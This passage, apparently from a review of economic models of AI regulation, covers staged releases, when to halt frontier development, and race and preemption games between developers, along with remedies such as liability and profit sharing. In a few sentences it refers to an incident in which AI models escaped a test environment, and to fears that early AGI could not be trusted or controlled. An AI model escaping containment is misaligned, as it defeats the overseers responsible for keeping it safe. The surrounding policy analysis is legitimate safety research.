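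Gans expects laboratory results to carry over well for products such as drugs and building materials. Such results are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everybody uses it.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also assumes that people discover harm only through use, and finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. But payment afterwards is a poor remedy for catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for damage larger than its assets, and after human extinction there would be no one left to compensate.

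### Release, test or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues studied the release of a finished AI system whose harm to other people grows with the number of users. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefits, the regulator should allow full release. Otherwise it should limit the developer to a small-group test, often called a sandbox, and use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system.

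In their model, a test with *n* users yields information with probability (*n*/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how much a small test misses. If κ is one million, a test with a thousand users has a 50 percent chance of yielding information when α is 0.1 and a 3 percent chance when α is 0.5.

The regulator needs limits because taxes fail when developers are more optimistic than society and keep their beliefs private. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little for it later. If the tax depended on developers' stated beliefs, they could lower it by pretending to be pessimistic. In the model, a cap on users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a real example of a limited release, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April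 2026.

Their advice assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm. When release is irreversible, they give the second period no weight, so tests have no value and the regulator should simply permit or forbid the system. That conclusion is too strong when release can be gradual, because even if a small group can never stop using a system, its experience can still help the regulator decide whether to let everyone else have it.

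### Where the advice differs

| Model | What people learn | How they learn it | Can they reverse the step? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limits | Whether the technology is beneficial or harmful | By doing and by waiting | No | Set a cap and raise it only as the evidence allows |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, tax and quota | Whether the technology is beneficial or harmful | By doing | No | Charge a fixed tax and impose a hard quota |
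| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster will come | By waiting | Only in some sectors | Adopt gradually, least dangerous sectors first |
| Gans | Whether AI does more harm than good | By doing, or in a laboratory | He considers both cases | Adopt quickly if reversible, otherwise partially or not yet |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | How much harm a system does | Through a limited release | Yes | Test risky systems, then approve or withdraw them |

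In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn nothing from using AI that they wouldn't learn by waiting, so there is no reason to recommend early use as an experiment. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might bring useful knowledge or more danger. Gans argues for speed because he assumes that people do learn from using AI. His argument is strongest when people can reverse adoption. When they can't, his advice is much closer to limiting the speed of adoption.

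The hard caps come from assumptions about the developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that it is more willing to take risks than society is and may have private information, while Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is too optimistic. A regulator who knew how each firm's incentives differed from society's could instead use taxes, such as the sector-specific ones Acemoglu and Lensman propose.

### What a small trial can reveal about a stronger system

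Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. Whether this works depends on whether the experiment is small in its number of users or in the abilities of the system tested. A trial of a chatbot on a thousand people may reveal a good deal about the same chatbot with a million users, but it is a weaker guide to a successor with new abilities.

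These models mostly assume that this difficulty does not arise. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer releases the same algorithm it tested. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more capable technology can do more damage but is no more likely to cause a disaster. In the speed-limit model, a harmful technology does harm at every level, so an AI cannot be useful up to some level of capability and dangerous beyond it. None of the papers measures how well findings about weaker AI systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones.

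The first theorem offers no protection here, because its guarantee depends on what the regulator knows. If early levels give no evidence of a later danger, a regulator could raise the cap in good faith and cause a catastrophe without contradicting the theorem.

Suppose the trial in the example of the small first step exposes a dangerous technology only with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. The plan is then better than refusing only if *s* × *q* exceeds about 0.56. A trial that catches 70 percent of dangers, followed by a halt that works 70 percent of the time, is not good enough, since the product is 0.49.

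Misjudging the trial is worse. Suppose the government thinks the trial catches 90 percent of dangers when it catches only 30 percent. After a clean result, it puts the chance of danger at 9 percent and goes ahead, expecting a gain of about 6.5. The true chance is 41 percent, so going ahead means an expected loss of about 2.1. Repeating the trial helps only if each round could catch something the others missed. If the danger appears only above a level that no trial has reached, even a hundred clean results leave the chance at 50 percent.

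The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that weaker systems can give useful warnings. But a cap on public release would not have covered the internal prototype involved, so a speed limit for AI would have to apply to training and internal testing as well.

A regulator could also check whether small steps help researchers predict what comes next. Before each increase in the cap, researchers would use current models to predict how the next model will behave, and they would compare the predictions with the results afterwards. Frequent errors would be a reason to take smaller steps or hold the cap where it is. Accurate predictions would justify more confidence about the next small step, though not about a large jump.

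## When to halt, and for how long

The ability to halt AI development is worth little to someone who uses it at the wrong time. If a halt comes too early, researchers may have only weak models to study, and if it comes too late, it may prevent nothing. The basic rule, for both starting a halt and extending one, is that another month of waiting is justified if it reduces future risk by more than the risk run and the benefit lost during that month combined.

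Suppose the next model has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. During a halt, existing models carry a 0.2 percent monthly chance of catastrophe, and each month of delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 0.3 percent. The first month removes 1 percentage point of risk, and these two losses offset about half a point, so the halt is worthwhile. After a little over a year, the risk reaches 10 percent. Another month would then remove only half a point, which roughly equals the losses from waiting, so development should resume.

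The condition can therefore justify ending a halt while the danger is still considerable. It also assumes that research produces results steadily. If a study takes a year to produce anything, only the last month meets the condition, so a government has to compare whole halts of different lengths.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. Step hazard comes from a single move, such as creating the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the step hazard, but state hazard accumulates in the meantime.

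In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay also leaves more time for other catastrophes, but natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add a risk of only about 0.0001 percent a year. War and engineered diseases add more, but all these dangers together would have to reach about 1 percent a year before delay stopped being worthwhile. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 63 percent.

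### Bostrom's case for an early launch

McAleese's comparison leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes them central. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His analysis is "person-affecting", meaning it counts only the interests of people alive now.

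In the simplest version, people have 40 more years to live on average. If AI lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97.1 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, *x* would have to be below 33.3 percent.

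Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, much smaller risks are a reason to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk falls to

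(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds follow from the formula.

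| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

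Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting loses more lives than it saves, so people should accept a high risk. When progress is fast, they should wait until the risk is low, which happens soon. With a starting risk of 50 percent, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about ten years.

Some of these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the table gives no wait. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent makes the best wait 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait returns to zero, and if each extra year of life adds a little less than the one before, it becomes 4.4 years. When research halves the risk each year, the same changes leave the wait between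 3.2 and 3.9 years. The best wait in Bostrom's model is therefore less sensitive to these assumptions for people who expect fast safety progress.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier date than people who are healthy and comfortable, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

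### A short pause near the end

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary over time. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it has been built, they can study it directly and use it to speed up their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress that soon fades.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The best pause before launch is 3.6 months if the risk started at 5 percent, 9.4 months if it started at 20 percent and 1.3 years if it started at 50 percent. The longest of these pauses ends when the yearly rate drops from 25 to 5 percent, with the launch risk still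 at about 20 percent.

If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best policy in Bostrom's model would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By the same arithmetic, the launch risk would be about 26 percent.

Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. Bostrom assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and that nobody knows at first which of seven risk levels applies. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow an earlier launch. He adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, which requires a working ability to halt.

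The late pause looks attractive partly because, in the model, catastrophe can happen only at launch. In the Hugging Face breach, however, AI models escaped from a test environment. Suppose that keeping an unreleased AGI carried a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe. In the scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, the launch risk is about 27 percent when the fastest research ends. Another month's pause would then lower the launch risk by about 0.6 percentage points, but keeping the system for that month would add about 0.7 points of risk. The pause should therefore end after three and a half months instead of 1.3 years, and researchers would have more reason to do safety work before such a system exists.

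### Future people, consent and the end of a pause

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider analysis for later. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for choosing which question to publish on first.

The omission makes a large difference. Suppose a catastrophe would do nine times as much harm to future generations as to people alive today, and a delay would do future generations no harm. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, including future generations in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait from 9 years to about 38 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 1 percent. Other threats to humanity would shorten the wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays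 can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk.

Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He offers no survey, but the formula cannot refute his guess, because it measures how long people would live, not which risks they would accept.

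It may also be impossible for anyone to end a pause at the right time. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause lasts only until a rival catches up, which may be too soon. A government moratorium or a treaty could last too long. Bostrom points out that the people in charge might always be too young and healthy to feel much urgency, so each new group of officials finds its own reasons to wait. One safeguard would be to let a halt lapse unless officials could show what risk the next few months of research is expected to remove.

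Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire:

- It comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Rules add paperwork without reducing the real dangers.
- Development moves to less careful countries, secret projects or the military.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce it.

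He concludes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Better preparation could avoid several of these failures, which is a reason to build the ability to halt before anyone needs it. Preparation would help less with the last one, because an effective halt needs some system of control.

### The argument against waiting to halt

A plan to pause late requires someone to recognise when development has reached that stage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody can do this reliably, because researchers have no dependable way to predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. They therefore propose a cautious limit, a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already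 taken about four times that amount.

The strength of this argument depends on how good the warnings are. Suppose the danger is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten generations of models, and that each safe generation is worth 1 and the dangerous one −50. Without a warning system, training the next generation has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1. With a test that is run before training and never gives false alarms, going ahead would be worthwhile if the test had more than an 82 percent chance of catching the dangerous generation. After eight safe generations, the next has a 50 percent chance of being the dangerous one, and the test would need more than a 98 percent chance of catching it. A run of safe generations could therefore make people less careful when they need a more reliable test.

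Scher and colleagues also argue that a late halt has to cover more than an early one. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspections. If the model can do AI research, it may also find more efficient algorithms that undermine limits on chips.

They doubt that AGI would provide the burst of safety progress Bostrom expects. Early AGI systems might not work out how to align a superintelligence, and researchers might be unable to trust or control them. Lifland likewise thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping with the research.

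Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for one that could last decades, because leaders could always shorten it later. They suggest that conditions for lifting it could include several years of success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. If Bostrom is right about how pauses end, leaders may find a long halt harder to shorten than Scher and colleagues assume. By his figures, about 62 million people die in each year of waiting, although even a successful superintelligence would not immediately save all of them.

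### Keeping both a safety limit and a deadline

Gan's model combines two kinds of hazard with a limit on how long a country can wait. State hazard comes from operating the current AI, and step hazard comes from training a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it can increase the total risk if safety research achieves nothing. In one such case, stretching development from 18 to 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A halt removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

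Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that researchers build up and that makes every later model safer. In his scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year removes about 64 percent.

The scenario runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A month's pause at the start removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. After about month 16, a pause with the usual level of safety research adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer. This comparison leaves out lost benefits and assumes that the danger ends when the final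 model arrives. If the danger continued, late pauses would be worth more.

A government in Gan's model wants to make two promises. The first is to cap the combined hazard for three leading companies at about 4.9 percent a month, whereas the speed limits in the previous section capped the technology itself. The second is that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. The second promise leaves 30 months in all (18 + 12).

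Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months, which is within the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Research productivity must therefore be at least 0.57 times the assumed level, and in practice higher, because a company must also use some of its computing power to develop the model.

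### Learn first, then develop

Gan's policy for keeping both promises, "learn-then-replay", has two stages:

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its models. Meanwhile, its computing power grows fourfold.
2. It then follows the original 18-month development path, a year late. This now takes one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the other seven eighths go to safety research.

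The policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, the chance is 2 percent. But customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. A government that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a version with seven and a half months of initial research, which reduces the loss to 4.1 percent but also leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

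The research keeps the risk low. The ceiling alone would do little to limit it, because a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would result in a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

These inputs are scenario judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year a rival would need. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the Project's view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40 percent, and from his own assumption that such a regime would work like a 12-month pause at the start. Lowering the full-speed risk and the ceiling together would change the 8 percent figure but not the required productivity.

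Gan and Bostrom differ on timing largely because they make different assumptions about how quickly safety research improves. In Gan's main scenario, it is best to begin a 12-month pause immediately, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of early knowledge also loses its value along the way, the best time to begin is month 9, but a pause then lowers the risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, the rate of safety progress rises about 23-fold when AGI arrives. Amodei's view that researchers learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023 somewhat supports expecting a rise, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

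### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment from teams that advance its models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

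Lifland called the essay in which Amodei announced the delay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He thinks making the risk very small would take more years than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require international coordination.

At the rate in Gan's scenario, six weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 11 percent of later hazard. The reassigned staff and better security could reduce the danger further. The pause could also set Anthropic back considerably. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

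## How competition removes the value of waiting

Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic only because its rivals keep training. Most of the option models described so far leave out rivals, so whoever waits can still do the project later. When there is a rival, it may take the irreversible step while the developer waits. Acting early to prevent this is called preemption, and it can remove most of the value of waiting.

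### Two firms and one market

The factory in the earlier example costs $100 and is worth $100 today. If β is 2, a firm without rivals waits until the value reaches $200, and the option to wait is worth $25.

Now suppose two firms have the same opportunity and the first to build takes the whole market for good. A firm that planned to build at $200 would lose to one that built at $199, which would lose to one that built at $198. Each firm keeps lowering its threshold until both plan to build at $100, where building earns nothing, so the option to wait is worthless to both.

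Competition removes less of the value of waiting if the second firm can build later and take half the market. The second firm should then wait until the whole market is worth $400, and the first firm has the market to itself until then. The first firm builds when the market is worth about $133, because building first and building second are both worth $11 at that point. The option is worth $6.25 to each firm today, a quarter of its value without a rival.

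In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole established the general principle that firms compete to be first until competing has used up the advantage of being first. Later models by Weeds (2002) and Huisman and Kort (2003) added the random changes in value that real options theory studies.

Rivals may both hold back when the value of the prize is volatile enough and the research uncertain enough. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) calls this result, which comes from Weeds, the "sleeping patent" equilibrium. Weeds compared such firms to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. Firms race when a head start is worth more than the shared wait it ends, as when starting first secures the prize. Each does better to wait if starting would mainly provoke the rival to start too and the project might fail anyway.

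### Tan's model of the AI race

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, applied preemption to artificial general intelligence. Two sides, such as the United States and China, can each deploy it, and the game ends when one does. The AI is worth *V* and costs the leader *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value. If it is unsafe, each side loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

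- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Tan derives two thresholds from them. A side would rather lead than follow once the first payoff exceeds the second. Since (1 − π)*D* appears in both, it cancels, which leaves the preemption threshold

*V*_P = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero. The shared loss does not cancel there, and the survival threshold is

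*V*_S = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

If *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *S* is 0 and *D* is 100, then *V*_P is 1.25 and *V*_S is 26.25. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, where each side deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by coming second. At *V* = 10, for example, the leader's payoff is −13 and the follower's is −20.

If *D* were 1,000, the survival threshold would rise to about 251, but the preemption threshold would stay at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without making anyone more careful.

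Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the threshold for striking is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises as war becomes more destructive. With the same numbers, this threshold is 26.25, equal to the survival threshold for AI. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival does not strike when the other side waits, while an AI rival deploys.

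### Believing oneself the safer developer

The shared loss no longer cancels out when a developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Leading is then worth an extra *D* × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. He gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who have justified speed this way.

If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 10, or ten times the cost of deployment. The developer would then deploy an AI that brought it no benefit, to keep the rival from deploying first. If both developers reason this way, each believes it is the safer one, and at least one of them is wrong.

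A developer who thinks the rival is safer should be more patient. With the rival's chance at 0.9, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 13.75.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would change only people's estimates of *D*. With a saviour premium, it could even speed the race up. The Hugging Face breach is an early and partial test of this prediction, with mixed results. It strengthened calls for a slowdown, but OpenAI still released its next flagship model.

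### What the cancellation depends on

*D* cancels exactly only if the rival is about to deploy at the same moment with the same chance of safety. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that deploys later is safer. Suppose research removes 18 percent of the remaining risk each year and the rival would otherwise deploy in a year. Ignoring discounting, the preemption threshold is then 5.8 when *D* is 100 and about 47 when *D* is 1,000. The threshold again depends on the size of the catastrophe, even though the rival is certain to deploy.

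Tan also leaves out the possibility that both sides wait. The next table adds it, with a payoff of zero, and gives each side an even chance of going first if both rush.

| Value of the AI | Both wait | Deploy while the rival waits | Wait while the rival deploys | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −13 | −20 | −16.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | −20 | −8.5 |

At a value of 10, inside the suicide region, each side does best to wait if its rival waits and to rush if its rival rushes. Mutual waiting and mutual rushing are both stable, so whether the two sides wait depends on trust. At 30, above the region, each side does better by deploying whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

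According to Tan, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this describes a choice made before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may accurately describe the United States and China, but it is an assumption about what they expect of each other and does not follow from the cancellation of *D*.

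Tan's argument is easier to defend with preemption theory. With a value of 10 and the same rate of safety research, deployment becomes worthwhile for a lone developer after about four and a half years. On that date the follower would expect to lose about 8, so each side would rather deploy a day early, at almost no loss, than risk being second. Each side can foresee this, so the planned date keeps moving towards the present, as it did for the factory. Yet the two sides together would not gain from deployment until almost eight years had passed. Tan does not make this argument himself, because he compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the timing of deployment for future research.

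The table also shows what the ability to halt is worth. At a value of 10, being able to halt both sides would be worth 16.5 to each if they would otherwise rush, but being able to halt only oneself would be worth nothing, because using it would mean coming second.

### How much liability would be enough

Tan's first remedy is a private liability, written *K* here, which only the side that deploys an unsafe AI has to pay. It enters the leader's payoff and not the follower's, so it does not cancel. The preemption threshold becomes

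(*I* + (1 − π)*K*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

The December 2025 draft then states how large *K* must be to raise this threshold to *V*_S. Its formula is *K* ≥ *S*(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/(1 − *S*), which is zero when *S* is zero. No liability would then be needed in a winner-takes-all race, the case Tan considers most dangerous. But with *K* at zero the thresholds are still 1.25 and 26.25, so the formula must be wrong. Solving the draft's own equations gives

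*K* ≥ [(1 − 2*S*)*D* − *S*·*I*/(1 − π)] / (1 − *S*).

When *S* is zero, *K* must be at least *D*, which is 100 in the example. When *S* is 0.25, *K* must be at least 65, while the draft's formula gives 7.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), revised in May, drops the faulty formula and sets a stricter target. A social planner who counted both sides' losses would deploy only when *V* reached (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π, or 51.25 in the example. To meet this target in a winner-takes-all race, liability must be 2*D*, or 200. This derivation is correct. The revised proof that the suicide region grows with *D* has a sign error because it measures the region as *V*_P − *V*_S instead of *V*_S − *V*_P, but the claim holds once this is corrected.

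The factor is two because there are two players. This makes sense if the players are governments that are together responsible for everyone at risk. If they are companies, most of the people who would suffer belong to neither, and full liability would be many times larger.

Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as security. A smaller sum would still help, because a liability of 50 raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 13.75. He suggests holding the money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and taking it from any developer who deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows.

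This proposal differs from the equation, in which the developer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. A certain forfeit works like an addition to *I*, so a much smaller one is enough. In the example, a forfeit of 20 would raise the threshold to 26.25, and a forfeit of 40 would raise it to 51.25. A smaller forfeit would be easier to finance, but the proposal would depend on the certificate being reliable, since a developer with a certified but unsafe AI would forfeit nothing.

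### Sharing the prize

The second remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. A "windfall clause", for example, would commit the winner to share its profits from AI. By Tan's formula, the share that brings deployment to the planner's threshold is

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

This share is about 49 percent in the example. Smaller shares have surprisingly little effect. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the preemption threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5, and giving the follower 40 percent raises the threshold to 6.25.

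The two remedies work much better together. If the follower gets 40 percent, a liability of 36 is enough to reach the planner's threshold, compared with 200 when the winner takes everything.

Both remedies need someone to enforce them, and enforcement is hard in the race Tan describes. The United States and China have no common regulator that could hold their money. A promise to share would also have to bind a winner who, by assumption, dominates everyone else. The remedies are more practical for companies under one government, unless that government wants its own companies to win regardless of the consequences.

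### Firms with something to lose

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at Davos that January. Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that.

In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

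Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. A firm with that belief continues as long as the next step would increase its profits at a faster rate than the hazard threatens to end them. If it stops there, it knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. At least one firm also goes as far as it would if its rival had never started.

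In one example, a firm's advances increase the prize at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. The contest for market share adds another 0.5 when the two firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The paper's formula gives the latest stopping points, and the hazard determines the chances of disaster.

| Case | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| No contest for market share | 1.0 | 22% |
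| With the contest | 3.5 | 78% |
| With the contest and twice the hazard | 1.7 | 63% |

Competition does great damage in *Racing to Ruin*, as it does in Tan's model. But in *Racing to Ruin*, doubling the hazard halves the length of the race and lowers the total chance of disaster, whereas in Tan's model a larger catastrophe changes nothing. This is because the firms in *Racing to Ruin* have profits to lose, and each can respond when the other stops. Tan's follower is left with nothing either way, and deployment ends the game before anyone can respond.

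### Slow news and distrust

Restraint is harder when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm wants the other to stop first, so both overshoot. Under certain conditions on profits and hazard, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

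In the numerical example, disaster would strike after one unit of time on average, and endless racing is possible only if a rival would take more than 15 units on average to notice that a firm has stopped. Surviving to earn profits indefinitely is worth so much that a firm will stop first even if its rival may be slow to notice.

Distrust is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. With an average delay of two units and their other example values, there are three possibilities:

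- If each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, racing for ever and stopping at once are both equilibria.
- Above 17 percent, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls quickly. At 50 percent it is at most about 4 percent.

Tan assumes that the rival will deploy regardless, which amounts to having no trust. In this example, even a little trust would change the outcome, though the percentages depend on invented profits and hazards. Faster news can also do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

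The first of two assumptions that favour restraint is that stopping removes the danger. If existing AI remains dangerous after development stops, firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing rather than to its level. Adding a constant amount to the hazard then lengthens the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. This result is much closer to Tan's.

The second is that stopping is permanent. If firms can restart, the proof of the limit fails. The threat to resume could then support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

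### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months later, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both risk losing all future profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

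Each unit of capability increases a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard is constant above the safety level, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing together increases both firms' profits faster than the danger reduces their expected value.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
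- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at 90 percent of top speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety.

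Fudenberg and Koh therefore disagree with Tan, who thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. In the middle range, the payoffs do not have to change, because both firms prefer pacing and can sustain it if each expects the other to race for ever after any breach. Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh agree with Tan that firms will race unless something changes their incentives.

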